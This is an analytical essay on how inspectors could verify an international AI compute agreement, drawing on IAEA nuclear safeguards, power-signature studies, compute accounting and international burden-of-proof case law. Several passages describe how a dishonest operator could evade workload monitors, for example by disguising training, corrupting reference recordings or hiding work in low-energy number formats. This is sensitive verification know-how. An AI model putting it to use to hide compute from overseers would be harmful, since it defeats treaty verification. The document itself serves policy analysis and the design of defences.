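Inspectors will sometimes establish that something is missing without learning what happened to it. Nuclear safeguards allow for this. They are the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out to check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most safeguards agreements follow the model in INFCIRC/153, a 1972 document. Its paragraph 28 makes it an objective to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*,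 argues that this phrase frees the agency from an unrealistic standard of proof, since inspectors are unlikely ever to find an actual bomb.

Interpretations of the phrase differ. According to the blog post *For purposes unknown* (2025), Myron Kratzer, who helped lead the development of INFCIRC/153, pushed for the words. On the post's reading, they let inspectors report diversion as soon as they find material missing. Carlson thinks that not knowing the purpose is not enough. In his view, the IAEA's governing board needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not, and the agency must first investigate any reasonable explanation from the state. Carlson's reading seems better suited to compute, because honest operators will always have some hours they cannot explain.

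Under Article II(2)(a) of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, AI development that the inspectorate has not explicitly authorised, and that violates the limits in Article IV, "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would still have to prove that the development took place, broke a limit and lacked authorisation, but they would not have to prove the developer's purpose.

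The MIRI presumption helps inspectors who have already found the training run and face an argument about motives. It doesn't help with the 1.55 million leftover chip-hours, because nobody has shown that any training took place. The nuclear phrase helps inspectors who can show that material is missing but not where it went. A compute agreement modelled on paragraph 28 could require the state to explain the leftover hours. It would need to set a minimum amount, just as paragraph 28 covers only "significant quantities" of material.

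The presumption also works badly for innocent mistakes. Suppose a hospital trains a model to read X-rays and budgets 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the reporting threshold. A server fails, the hospital repeats part of the work, and the total reaches 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Nobody has reported or approved the run. If the reporting threshold counts as one of Article IV's limits, the parties would have to assume that the hospital was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues themselves write that models trained at this scale have so far appeared harmless.

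The draft softens this a little. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, but the run may resume if the inspectorate approves. This would help a hospital that noticed the overrun while the run was still going, but Article II offers no way to rebut the assumption after a run has finished.

Scher and colleagues disregard motives because they want an agreement that also prevents anyone from building superintelligence by accident. But Article IV already limits training regardless of motive. The presumption mainly makes the accusation more serious, by turning a breach of a numerical limit into a breach of the central promise not to seek superintelligence. That may be fair for a secret run at a hundred times the banned level. For smaller overruns, it would be better to let the state rebut the presumption with the code, the data and the fault report.

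### Telling training from inference

Inspectors also need a way to check a declared use without relying on the operator's word. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed modelling the physical signatures of different workloads, such as their power use, as an unsolved problem. Several groups tested the idea in 2026 and got encouraging results on a small scale.

The easiest evidence to collect is the log of readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. When they disguised training in 20 ways, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43%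 and 87%. An operator who controls the chips' software could also falsify the log, so the method depends on tamper-resistant hardware.

An inspector's own sensor avoids that dependence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From these they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to their software. Training stood out mainly because power dips briefly when the chip updates the model's parameters.

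Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises and caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with training that changes only a small fraction of the parameters. They detected it in 48–88% of cases, and in at least 98% after adding a rule specifically for detecting the dip. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

Both pairs of researchers built software to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used recordings of only the declared work as its reference and flagged anything that differed. This suits a purpose-based declaration well, since an alarm indicates undeclared work and inspectors do not have to anticipate every disguise. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It caught all 188 episodes of training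 hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The weakness of this method is the reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice that fault, but a dishonest operator could do more damage by secretly training while inspectors make the recording. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss the best-hidden training completely, without causing any extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they ran themselves.

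A sensor on every chip would be expensive, and a meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, when many chips train together. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but they still caught at least 87% of such runs by monitoring for a full day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required about two to four times as much compute for the same result. Innocent work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

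Power is much less informative about the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the declared number format, because an operator can do hidden work in a format that uses less energy per operation. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose other strict conditions, the figure fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to the 8,000 H100s over 90 days, 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could still be hidden, well above the limit in the MIRI draft's ban.

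Network traffic could provide separate evidence, but the methods are less mature. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem to confirm, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the declared work. For now, the connection limits that Scher and Thiergart favour look more practical, because they make large-scale training inefficient even if no one recognises it.

None of these experiments took place in a working data center with thousands of chips. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the building-level results come from simulated power data. On this evidence, inspectors could probably use power sensors to decide where to ask questions, but it is too early to treat normal readings as proof that a declaration is true.

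### Objections to declaring use

A cluster may serve customers by day and train models at night, and operators often replace their models. A common objection is therefore that uses change too quickly to declare. States could deal with much of this by declaring routine work afterwards, from logs, and seeking approval in advance only for large training runs. Frequent changes are a bigger problem for monitoring by power signature, because inspectors would have to record the signature of each new kind of work. Even the same work can vary in signature from day to day. In Kimpson's experiments, comparison with a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

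Another objection is that the categories overlap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may become unreliable as models gain more of their ability from computing done while they are in use. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data already blur it. In both, a model first generates attempts or text, and a sensor that looks for parameter updates would probably register that stage as inference. The best reply is to have states declare the stages separately and name the model that each one served. The parties could then change which stages count towards a limit without needing new records. They would still have to take the link between the stages largely on trust, or check it by re-running some of the work.

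Secrecy is probably the most serious objection. Customers' prompts can contain medical records or intelligence, and some AI companies promise not to keep them. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the exposure:

- large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request
- operators could delete data after a few days if inspectors found no discrepancies
- inspectors could choose a small random sample for storage without seeing the contents
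- small customers could simply state that their use complied

The declaration can also be less detailed if the rule is narrow. Baker and colleagues note that if an agreement limits only AI development, inspectors need to know how much compute went to development and how much to other purposes, but they do not have to verify what those purposes were. A defence ministry could then declare 12 million chip-hours of inference without saying what it had asked the model. It would still need to give inspectors some way to confirm that the work was inference.

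Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft provides exemptions for legitimate projects that are too large for the general limits. The inspectorate could grant them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. An exemption could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also make the hospital's overrun much easier to explain to the inspectorate.

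Exemptions based on purpose create an incentive to mislabel, and any exemption for recommender systems in US chip rules would do the same. A developer could train a general language model mostly on medical text and call it medical technology. It would be safer to base the exemption on what the finished model can do, as the European Commission does with speech-transcription models. The MIRI draft already lets the inspectorate request copies of a model during and after a monitored training run. Inspectors could test those copies, and a developer would lose the exemption if its "medical" model could also write good software.

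## How inspectors find an anomaly in a declaration

Material accountancy, the bookkeeping at the centre of nuclear safeguards, is a well-developed method for finding an anomaly in a declaration. A plant's operator calculates how much nuclear material should be present, measures how much is present and reports the difference. IAEA inspectors check the figures. A compute agreement could apply the same procedure to chips and computing, but it would work much better for chips.

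### Material unaccounted for

The model safeguards agreement INFCIRC/153, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, has states divide their nuclear sites into "material balance areas". These are areas where the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. An area's book inventory is the last measured stock, adjusted for every recorded arrival and departure since. Its physical inventory is what the operator finds at the next stocktaking. The difference between the two is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

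MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Under paragraph 30, the IAEA must state this amount for each area and period and give the limits of accuracy. Without those limits, nobody could tell whether measurement error could explain a shortfall of five kilograms.

Some nuclear material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies in a storage pool. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the material unaccounted for (MUF) for such items should be zero. Any other figure indicates a problem that inspectors should investigate, though it may only be a bookkeeping mistake. Other material is a powder, liquid or gas that operators have to weigh and sample. Instruments drift, samples vary and some material sticks to the inside of pipes, so a nonzero MUF is normal. It can even be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained material.

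The glossary lists the measurement error to expect when an operator balances its accounts. One standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel and 25% for a waste store. If a plutonium plant handles 1,000 kilograms between stocktakings, 1% is 10 kilograms. That is more than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, the approximate amount of plutonium from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors usually set the alarm so that an honest plant triggers it about 1% of the time, which here means a shortfall of about 23 kilograms. Someone who took 8 kilograms would trigger it only about 6% of the time.

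An operator can remove material, record the loss truthfully and hope that it passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). An operator can also leave the missing material on the books, so that inspectors will find the gap only if they measure the contents of the containers. Or the operator can exaggerate an ordinary loss, such as waste, until the books balance. A dishonest data center operator could use all three methods to hide computing, for example by exaggerating idle time and repairs.

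### Counting chips

Chips can be counted individually, so a data center's records should match the physical count exactly. Suppose a data center opens the quarter with 10,000 chips, receives 600 and sends away 200. Its book inventory is 10,400. If inspectors count 10,385, then 15 chips are missing, and the state's register shows which ones. Measurement error cannot explain the gap. For each missing serial number, either the chip is somewhere else or the records are wrong, and the state can explain each case separately.

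Many anomalies will have ordinary explanations. A technician may have mistyped a number, left a faulty chip in a cupboard or received a replacement with a new serial number. But small shortfalls can add up. Fifteen H100s in one place are too few to form a cluster that the MIRI draft covers, but 15 from each of 100 sites make 1,500. Similarly, the IAEA keeps a running total of each area's material unaccounted for (MUF) over successive periods, because someone could take a little in each one.

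Inspectors would not have to check every chip. The IAEA estimates the size of the random sample it needs with a formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of declared items, D is the number of missing or fake items that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the chance they will accept of finding none of them. Suppose a state has secretly replaced 500 of 10,000 chips with dummies. Inspectors who check 46 chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy. If the state has replaced only 16 chips, they would have to check 1,341 for the same chance. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise every dummy they check.

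A nuclear operator can also borrow material from a second plant while inspectors are visiting the first, so that they count it twice. The IAEA can respond by inspecting both plants at the same time. Unless the operator could alter them, serial numbers would make borrowing chips riskier, because inspectors would find the same numbers at both sites.

Between counts, inspectors can seal server cabinets or film them so that they do not have to recount hardware that nobody has touched. A broken seal would be an anomaly, but someone might only have opened the cabinet to replace a fan. The IAEA likewise holds that an anomaly in its own seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and its inspectors check the material itself to find out.

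### Measuring computing

Computing is a flow and leaves no stock for inspectors to count afterwards, so they have to estimate it. The nearest equivalent of MUF is unexplained compute:

unexplained compute = (chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilisation) − declared workloads

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Avellar and Grunewald multiply the same four factors in their proposal for cloud providers to report how much compute each customer used. Providers would report twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. If a provider cannot measure utilisation directly, it could assume a default value or infer the FLOP from power use.

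Inspectors can establish the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the period fairly well. Utilisation is much harder. Take a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents that runs for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.78 × 10⁶ × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the true utilisation was 45%, the site performed about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than the inspectors calculated, nearly four times the MIRI draft's threshold for banning a training run. To rule out one banned run, inspectors would need to know the utilisation to within 1.3 percentage points.

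Site totals alone therefore cannot reveal one banned run at a large site. With the same five-point error, however, an operator could not hide 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at a site with fewer than about 2,600 H100-equivalents, though it could split the work across several such sites.

Five points is a moderate estimate of the error. Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with physical measurements. They also describe ordinary engineering choices that could make an honest declaration look wrong. For example, training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. The chips then perform more operations than the model requires, about a third more if the software recalculates everything. A developer using the standard rule of thumb could declare a permitted run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP while the chips performed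 1.2 × 10²⁴. Unless the treaty specified which figure counts, the developer and the inspectors could disagree in good faith about whether the run was legal.

The weather also affects chips' output, because hot chips may have to slow down. Baker and colleagues cite a report from Meta that its chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained Llama 3. In the example above, 2% of the total is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

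Inspectors could try to reduce the error by drawing up accounts every week instead of every quarter. This helps with random errors, which partly cancel out. If 13 weekly estimates are each wrong by about five points in either direction, their average is wrong by about 1.4 points, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the quarter. More frequent accounts do not help with systematic errors, which stay the same across measurements. An inspectorate that misjudges how efficient an operator's software is will probably misjudge it the same way every week, so most of the five-point error would remain.

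Inspectors need evidence about individual jobs to find a single run. One way to get it is with software that distinguishes training from other work by its power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another, in which inspectors would record a hash and a time for all the traffic entering and leaving a data center. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. If inspectors had a question later, the operator would have to show that the declared jobs matched the recorded traffic.

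This would be far more informative than a quarterly total, but honest operators could still fail to produce a match. Some models send each input to one of several specialised sub-networks. Baker and colleagues point out that the software may choose a different sub-network when the best one is busy, so rerunning a job may not give exactly the same output.

### Comparing declarations with outside evidence

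If a state leaves a chip or a site out of its declaration altogether, the omission will not show up as a gap in the state's own records, so inspectors need outside evidence to find it. The IAEA already uses trade records, satellite images, scientific papers and information that one state volunteers about another, such as a report that it refused an export to that state. A compute inspectorate could use similar material, although any of it can disagree with an honest declaration.

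The most useful comparison is probably between sellers' and buyers' records. If one nuclear plant records a shipment of 100 kilograms and the plant that receives it measures 95, the accounts must show a "shipper/receiver difference" of five kilograms. The IAEA also matches shipments with receipts across borders. Twice a year it sends states the results and asks about any mismatches. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access, report their exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter. If the IAEA asks, the importing state must confirm a shipment within 60 days.

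For chips, inspectors would compare the manufacturer's deliveries with the buyer's register. Timing alone would cause many mismatches. Under the MIRI draft, states update their registers at least every 90 days, so a chip that arrives the day after an update could be missing from the register for almost three months. Inspectors could avoid most of these false leads by also checking the advance notices of transfers. Other mismatches would take longer to resolve. For example, the manufacturer may have sold the chips to a server maker that exported the finished machines, or the seller may count circuit boards while the buyer counts chips.

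Inspectors can run a rougher version of the same check with customs data. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in AI chip imports that far exceeds the needs of a region's declared data centers. They treat such a surge as a sign of non-compliance, which seems too quick, because the importer may be stockpiling before a tariff takes effect, or the country may be a trading hub that re-exports most of the chips. Customs data also miss chips that a country makes for itself.

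Power use can give inspectors a second estimate of how much computing a site did. Wasil and colleagues think energy measurements may only be accurate enough to detect large violations. They cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. Such comparisons can mislead, because an economy that moves from steelmaking to services can grow while using less energy. Similarly, a data center's power use can rise because of a heatwave, inefficient cooling or other machines in the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

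Kimpson and colleagues explain why power readings are least conclusive at the busiest sites. If energy were the only constraint, uncertainty about the energy each honest operation needs would let an operator hide an amount of work equal to that uncertainty multiplied by the amount of honest work, divided by the energy each hidden operation needs. Doubling the honest work would therefore about double the work that could be hidden this way. Uncertainty about the machines' overhead would let the operator hide some more. A better declaration can narrow the uncertainty about the honest work, but inspectors need measurements of the hardware itself, such as its clock speed and voltage, to establish how little energy the hidden work could use.

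Satellite images are better for finding buildings than for measuring what happens inside them. The IAEA uses images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections. In a compute agreement, a large new building with rows of cooling units and no entry in the register would be an obvious anomaly. It might be a cryptocurrency mine, an ordinary cloud data center without AI chips, or a hall whose owner has not yet bought any chips. Heat is another clue because chips give off a lot of it, but so do many factories. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could try to hide a data center by putting it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant.

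Inspectors can also compare one state's declaration with another's. If a German company rents chips in Malaysia, the Malaysian data center's customer records should agree with Germany's report of the training run. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers also share information, since a customer trying to evade a limit could divide the work among several of them. Records could disagree for innocent reasons if the run crossed the end of a reporting period, the customer rented through a foreign subsidiary, or the two governments counted reinforcement learning differently.

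Tips from other governments need particular care because they may be mistaken, or selected to embarrass a rival. The IAEA reviews and validates the information it collects before relying on it. A compute inspectorate would have at least as much reason to do so, because few governments have large stocks of chips and those that do compete strongly with each other.

Wasil and colleagues argue for combining several methods so that the strengths of some cover the weaknesses of others. This works best when the methods fail for different reasons. For example, a shipping record and a power reading are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, but two estimates of computing could easily be if both rely on the operator's utilisation figure.

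### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 500 sites each report four times a year, so that the inspectorate receives 2,000 reports. Two of the reports conceal real violations. The inspectorate's test flags 80% of violations and 5% of honest reports. In an average year, the result would be:

1,998 × 0.05 ≈ 100 false alarms

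2 × 0.80 = 1.6 true alarms

Only about one alarm in 63 would be real. An honest state with 100 sites would face about 20 alarms a year, so the number of alarms against a state is poor evidence of dishonesty unless inspectors also know how many sites the state has.

The inspectorate could lower the false-alarm rate to 1%, which is typical in nuclear accountancy. That would produce about 20 false alarms a year, and if the test still caught 80% of violations, one alarm in 13 or 14 would be real. The test would probably catch fewer than 80%, because a stricter threshold usually lets more violations through, as the plutonium example showed.

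A second, independent test would help more. If it were as accurate as the first, and the inspectorate acted only on reports that failed both, there would be about five false alarms and 1.3 true ones, so about one alarm in five would be real. But the inspectorate would catch 64% of violations instead of 80%. The improvement would also be smaller if the tests shared a source of error. For instance, a heatwave could distort both an estimate of utilisation and a reading of power use.

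Continuous monitoring makes false alarms more common because it gives a test many more chances to go wrong. Suppose a power monitor on a single chip raises one false alarm every nine hours of honest work. A site with 10,000 monitored chips would then produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for patterns that persist over time or across many chips, and ignore most individual alarms.

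False alarms are also expensive if each one leads to an investigation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's physical inventory, which takes a lot of time and money. Asking for an invoice or a job log is much cheaper, and they list a request for clarification as the mildest possible response.

The IAEA similarly distinguishes a "discrepancy", which is an inconsistency in an operator's records or between those records and a state's reports, from an "anomaly". It reserves the second term for more serious conditions, such as a significant shortfall, tampering with IAEA equipment, refused access or a question that follow-up has failed to resolve. A discrepancy may lead to the conclusion that material is unaccountably missing only if nobody can find an innocent cause or another satisfactory explanation. In a compute agreement,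 a mismatch between a declaration and other evidence should likewise justify a question, but not a finding that the state has broken the rules.

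## How declarations and questions move the burden of proof

A mismatch entitles the inspectorate to ask a question, but one side still has to lose if the answer is inconclusive. In the earlier example of the 2,000 missing H100s, the state might have a genuine return invoice that the bankrupt manufacturer can no longer confirm. Under the ordinary rules of international courts, the accuser would then lose. A declaration system changes much of what happens before that point, but not necessarily who loses.

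### The default in international courts

In a dispute between states, the side that alleges a fact generally has to prove it. The classic ruling on how far control of territory changes this rule is the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and people were killed. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. A witness had seen mines being loaded onto Yugoslav minesweepers, but the judges wanted more certainty for such a serious charge. Britain was left with the argument that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

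The judges held that a state in Albania's position may have to give an explanation and cannot simply say it knows nothing. It may also have to say what it did to find out. But its control of the territory "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof". Because Britain could not gather direct evidence on Albanian soil, the judges let it rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

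Britain met that standard. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, some of it about 500 metres from the shore. In a test, experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. Albania also never opened an inquiry or protested about the mines. The judges concluded that it must have known about the minelaying.

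By the same reasoning, a rival could not claim that a government must know about every server room in its territory. The rival would have a much better case that the government knew about a particular building if the government had approved a 50-megawatt power connection for it and posted soldiers at the gate.

The accused state is also expected to help with the evidence. In the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina accused Uruguay of breaking a treaty on a river they share. The judges expected Argentina to submit its evidence first, but said that Uruguay should cooperate by providing relevant evidence in its possession. Argentina also argued that the treaty's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, or at least that the treaty placed the burden equally on both states. The judges rejected both arguments and found nothing in the treaty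 to support an equal burden. Negotiators of a compute agreement should therefore not expect a court to infer a reversed burden from the danger of advanced AI, and will have to write one into the text if they want it.

Courts are more flexible when the accuser would have to prove a negative. The International Court of Justice's *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010) concerned a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. Guinea said the Congolese authorities had denied him procedural rights. The judges did not expect Guinea to prove that something had not happened, because an authority that follows a procedure can usually produce documents to show it. Congo said it had released Diallo after two days and rearrested him about two months later, but it had no record of either event, so the judges found that it had held him continuously for 66 days.

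The judges did not treat every missing record as proof of a breach. They considered whether the duty normally produces paperwork and how much time had passed before drawing an inference. They also rejected Guinea's claim of a further arrest on 14 January 1996, because Guinea had no evidence for it. They said that neither side bears the burden alone on facts of this kind.

Restricted access can also count as evidence. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights drew inferences from the limited access that independent monitors had.

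### What a declaration changes

Without declarations, an accuser would have to prove that a state has the chips, that someone used them for training and that the run exceeded the limit. Once a state has made a declaration, the accuser can instead show that it is false, which is much easier. If a state has declared 8,000 chips at one address and inspectors count 8,500, the declaration is false, whatever the chips were used for. The accuser still bears the burden of persuasion, but only on a fact that inspectors can check by counting.

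The duty to declare also makes an omission a breach in itself. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster of 20 H100s would break the agreement even if it had been used only for weather forecasting. Inspectors who found it would not have to establish what it had been used for or why anyone had hidden it.

The duty to explain then moves the burden of production to the state. Once the inspectorate has shown a credible mismatch, the state has to provide serial numbers, invoices or access to the site. A case about terrorist financing is a useful parallel. In August 2014, Ukraine sent Russia two diplomatic notes naming people who were allegedly funding armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The notes also included account details and the kinds of items the money had bought.

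The International Court of Justice (2024) held that Russia did not have to freeze the accounts, because that duty required reasonable grounds for suspicion and the notes were too vague about the alleged terrorist acts to provide them. The notes were detailed enough to oblige Russia to investigate, because the treaty sets a lower threshold for that. Russia took about two months to reply, and then asked for "factual data" without specifying what it needed. Almost a year after the notes, it had not identified several of the people named. The court found Russia in breach of its duty to investigate, although nobody had proved that any of the suspects had financed terrorism.

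A compute agreement could treat questions the same way. A sales record showing 2,000 extra chips would be enough to require an answer but not to justify sanctions. A state that ignored the question, or asked for clarification without saying what was unclear, would breach the duty to explain, regardless of where the chips turned out to be.

None of these steps moves the burden of persuasion. The state with the unconfirmed invoice has answered the question, and the inspectorate still cannot show that the chips are running somewhere. The state would lose only if a further rule in the agreement counted the remaining doubt against it. The MIRI draft has such a rule for one narrow case. It treats a state that scrapped chips without a destruction certificate as still having them.

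The two burdens can be hard to tell apart when a state says nothing. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) describes a prima facie standard, under which a court treats one side's evidence as conclusive if the other side does not rebut it. A silent state can therefore lose even though its accuser has the burden of persuasion. Who bears that burden matters most when the state answers honestly but its answer does not settle the question.

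### Three ways to allocate the burden

Negotiators could choose among three broad designs:

| Design | What the state must do | Outcome if the invoice is genuine but nobody can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser proves the breach | cooperate over evidence it holds | no breach |
| The state explains a credible anomaly | answer the question by a deadline with information that others can check | no breach, but the inspectorate may look further |
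| The state demonstrates compliance throughout | satisfy the other parties at all times that it is complying | breach |

If the accuser carries the whole burden of proof, honest states are safe, but most competent cheats are too, because it would be hard to prove with the available instruments that a state had hidden a banned training run on a busy cluster.

Requiring an explanation makes weak instruments more useful, since their readings only have to be good enough to justify a question. Much then depends on what counts as a credible anomaly, and the 2024 ruling on terrorist financing gives some guidance. The judges accepted fairly general information but said that states need not investigate unsubstantiated allegations. A serial number, a date and a shipping record would probably be specific enough, but an anonymous claim that a country "has more chips than it admits" would not.

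The most demanding design requires a state to show that it is complying even when nobody has found a mismatch. Existing systems mostly use this design in limited ways. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the inspected state to demonstrate compliance during a challenge inspection, and some US chip rules contain presumptions that a company has to rebut.

Nuclear safeguards fall between the second and third designs. Under paragraph 19 of the model agreement INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the IAEA's Board of Governors can act if it concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify" that all of a state's declarable nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board does not have to find that the state diverted any material, so the state bears part of the risk that its compliance remains unproved.

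Paragraph 19 also limits how the Board can act on that doubt. The Board may, but need not, report the matter to the UN Security Council and take certain other measures. It must consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided, and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson reads the agreement as requiring the Board to have evidence that diversion is more likely than not. That reading would protect the state further, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "not able to verify".

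The state has little recourse against a paragraph 19 finding. Under paragraph 22, an arbitral tribunal can settle most disputes about the agreement, but not disputes over these findings. If the Board decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent for verification, the Board can call for that action under paragraph 18 without waiting for any dispute to end.

A compute agreement could copy this arrangement. Its governing body could declare that it was unable to verify the location of the 2,000 chips, without accusing the state of breaking the training ban. That seems the fairest description of the case with the bankrupt manufacturer, and it would justify inspecting the state more closely.

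In *IAEA Safeguards: Dealing preventively with non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed a stricter regime for states already in breach. The Security Council would give the agency wider access to people, places and documents in such a state. That access would end only when the agency concluded that the state's declarations were correct and complete and that it had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state would therefore have to demonstrate full compliance only after someone else had proved a violation.

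### Iraq: disarmament without records

Iraq spent twelve years under something close to the most demanding design. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles within 15 days, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. The IAEA supervised nuclear disarmament. A ban on Iraqi oil exports would remain until the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Any of the five permanent members could block that agreement, so the ban would stay in place as long as one of them still had doubts.

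Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without inspectors present or adequate records. By the time it admitted this in 1992, inspectors could no longer count what had been there. Until 1995, Iraq also denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August, the government admitted to more and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm. By then it had issued several incomplete declarations that it called "full, final and complete".

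Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which demanded another complete declaration. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages. It also handed over an air force document that Iraqi officials had taken from an inspector after she found it in 1998. According to the document, Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared using 19,500. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that 6,500 bombs, holding roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, were therefore unaccounted for.

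The following month, Blix warned the Council against concluding that the missing weapons existed, but said Iraq had to provide credible evidence that they did not. Iraq tried to do so by digging up bomb fragments from an old destruction site. It also proposed testing soil where it said it had poured away anthrax and the nerve agent VX. Inspectors doubted that such tests could show how much had gone into the ground.

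The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 without a further Council resolution. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles. It judged in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

The 6,500 bombs show why it is so hard to prove from incomplete records that no weapons remain. Iraq could not show how many bombs it had started with, so no number of fragments could prove that none were left. Handing over the air force document made Iraq's position worse, even though the inspectors wanted it to hand over documents. Its earlier lies had also given everyone reason to distrust its true statements.

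Putting the burden of persuasion on Iraq therefore led to the wrong conclusion about its weapons. The rule was not unreasonable given Iraq's record of deception, and it did not by itself cause the war. But once Iraq had destroyed the evidence, the rule could no longer distinguish a state that had disarmed from one that had not.

### South Africa: a negative that inspectors could partly check

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it let international inspectors examine its nuclear programme. According to its statement to the United Nations, it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September. In its declaration, it listed its nuclear material but did not mention the bombs. Because of long-standing suspicions, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete.

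The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that South Africa first offered inspectors operating records from the pilot plant that had made its highly enriched uranium. The inspectors considered these insufficient, and South Africa agreed to add accounting records, electricity consumption since 1980, records from a second plant and the history of its uranium imports. Safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many that went back to the mid-1970s.

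The inspectors could then calculate how much uranium the plant should have produced and compare the result with what South Africa had declared. They recalled reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). To rule out forgery, they had agencies in several countries date the ink and paper in samples of the records, and the agencies all reached the same result. South Africa also promised in writing to give access "anytime, anyplace".

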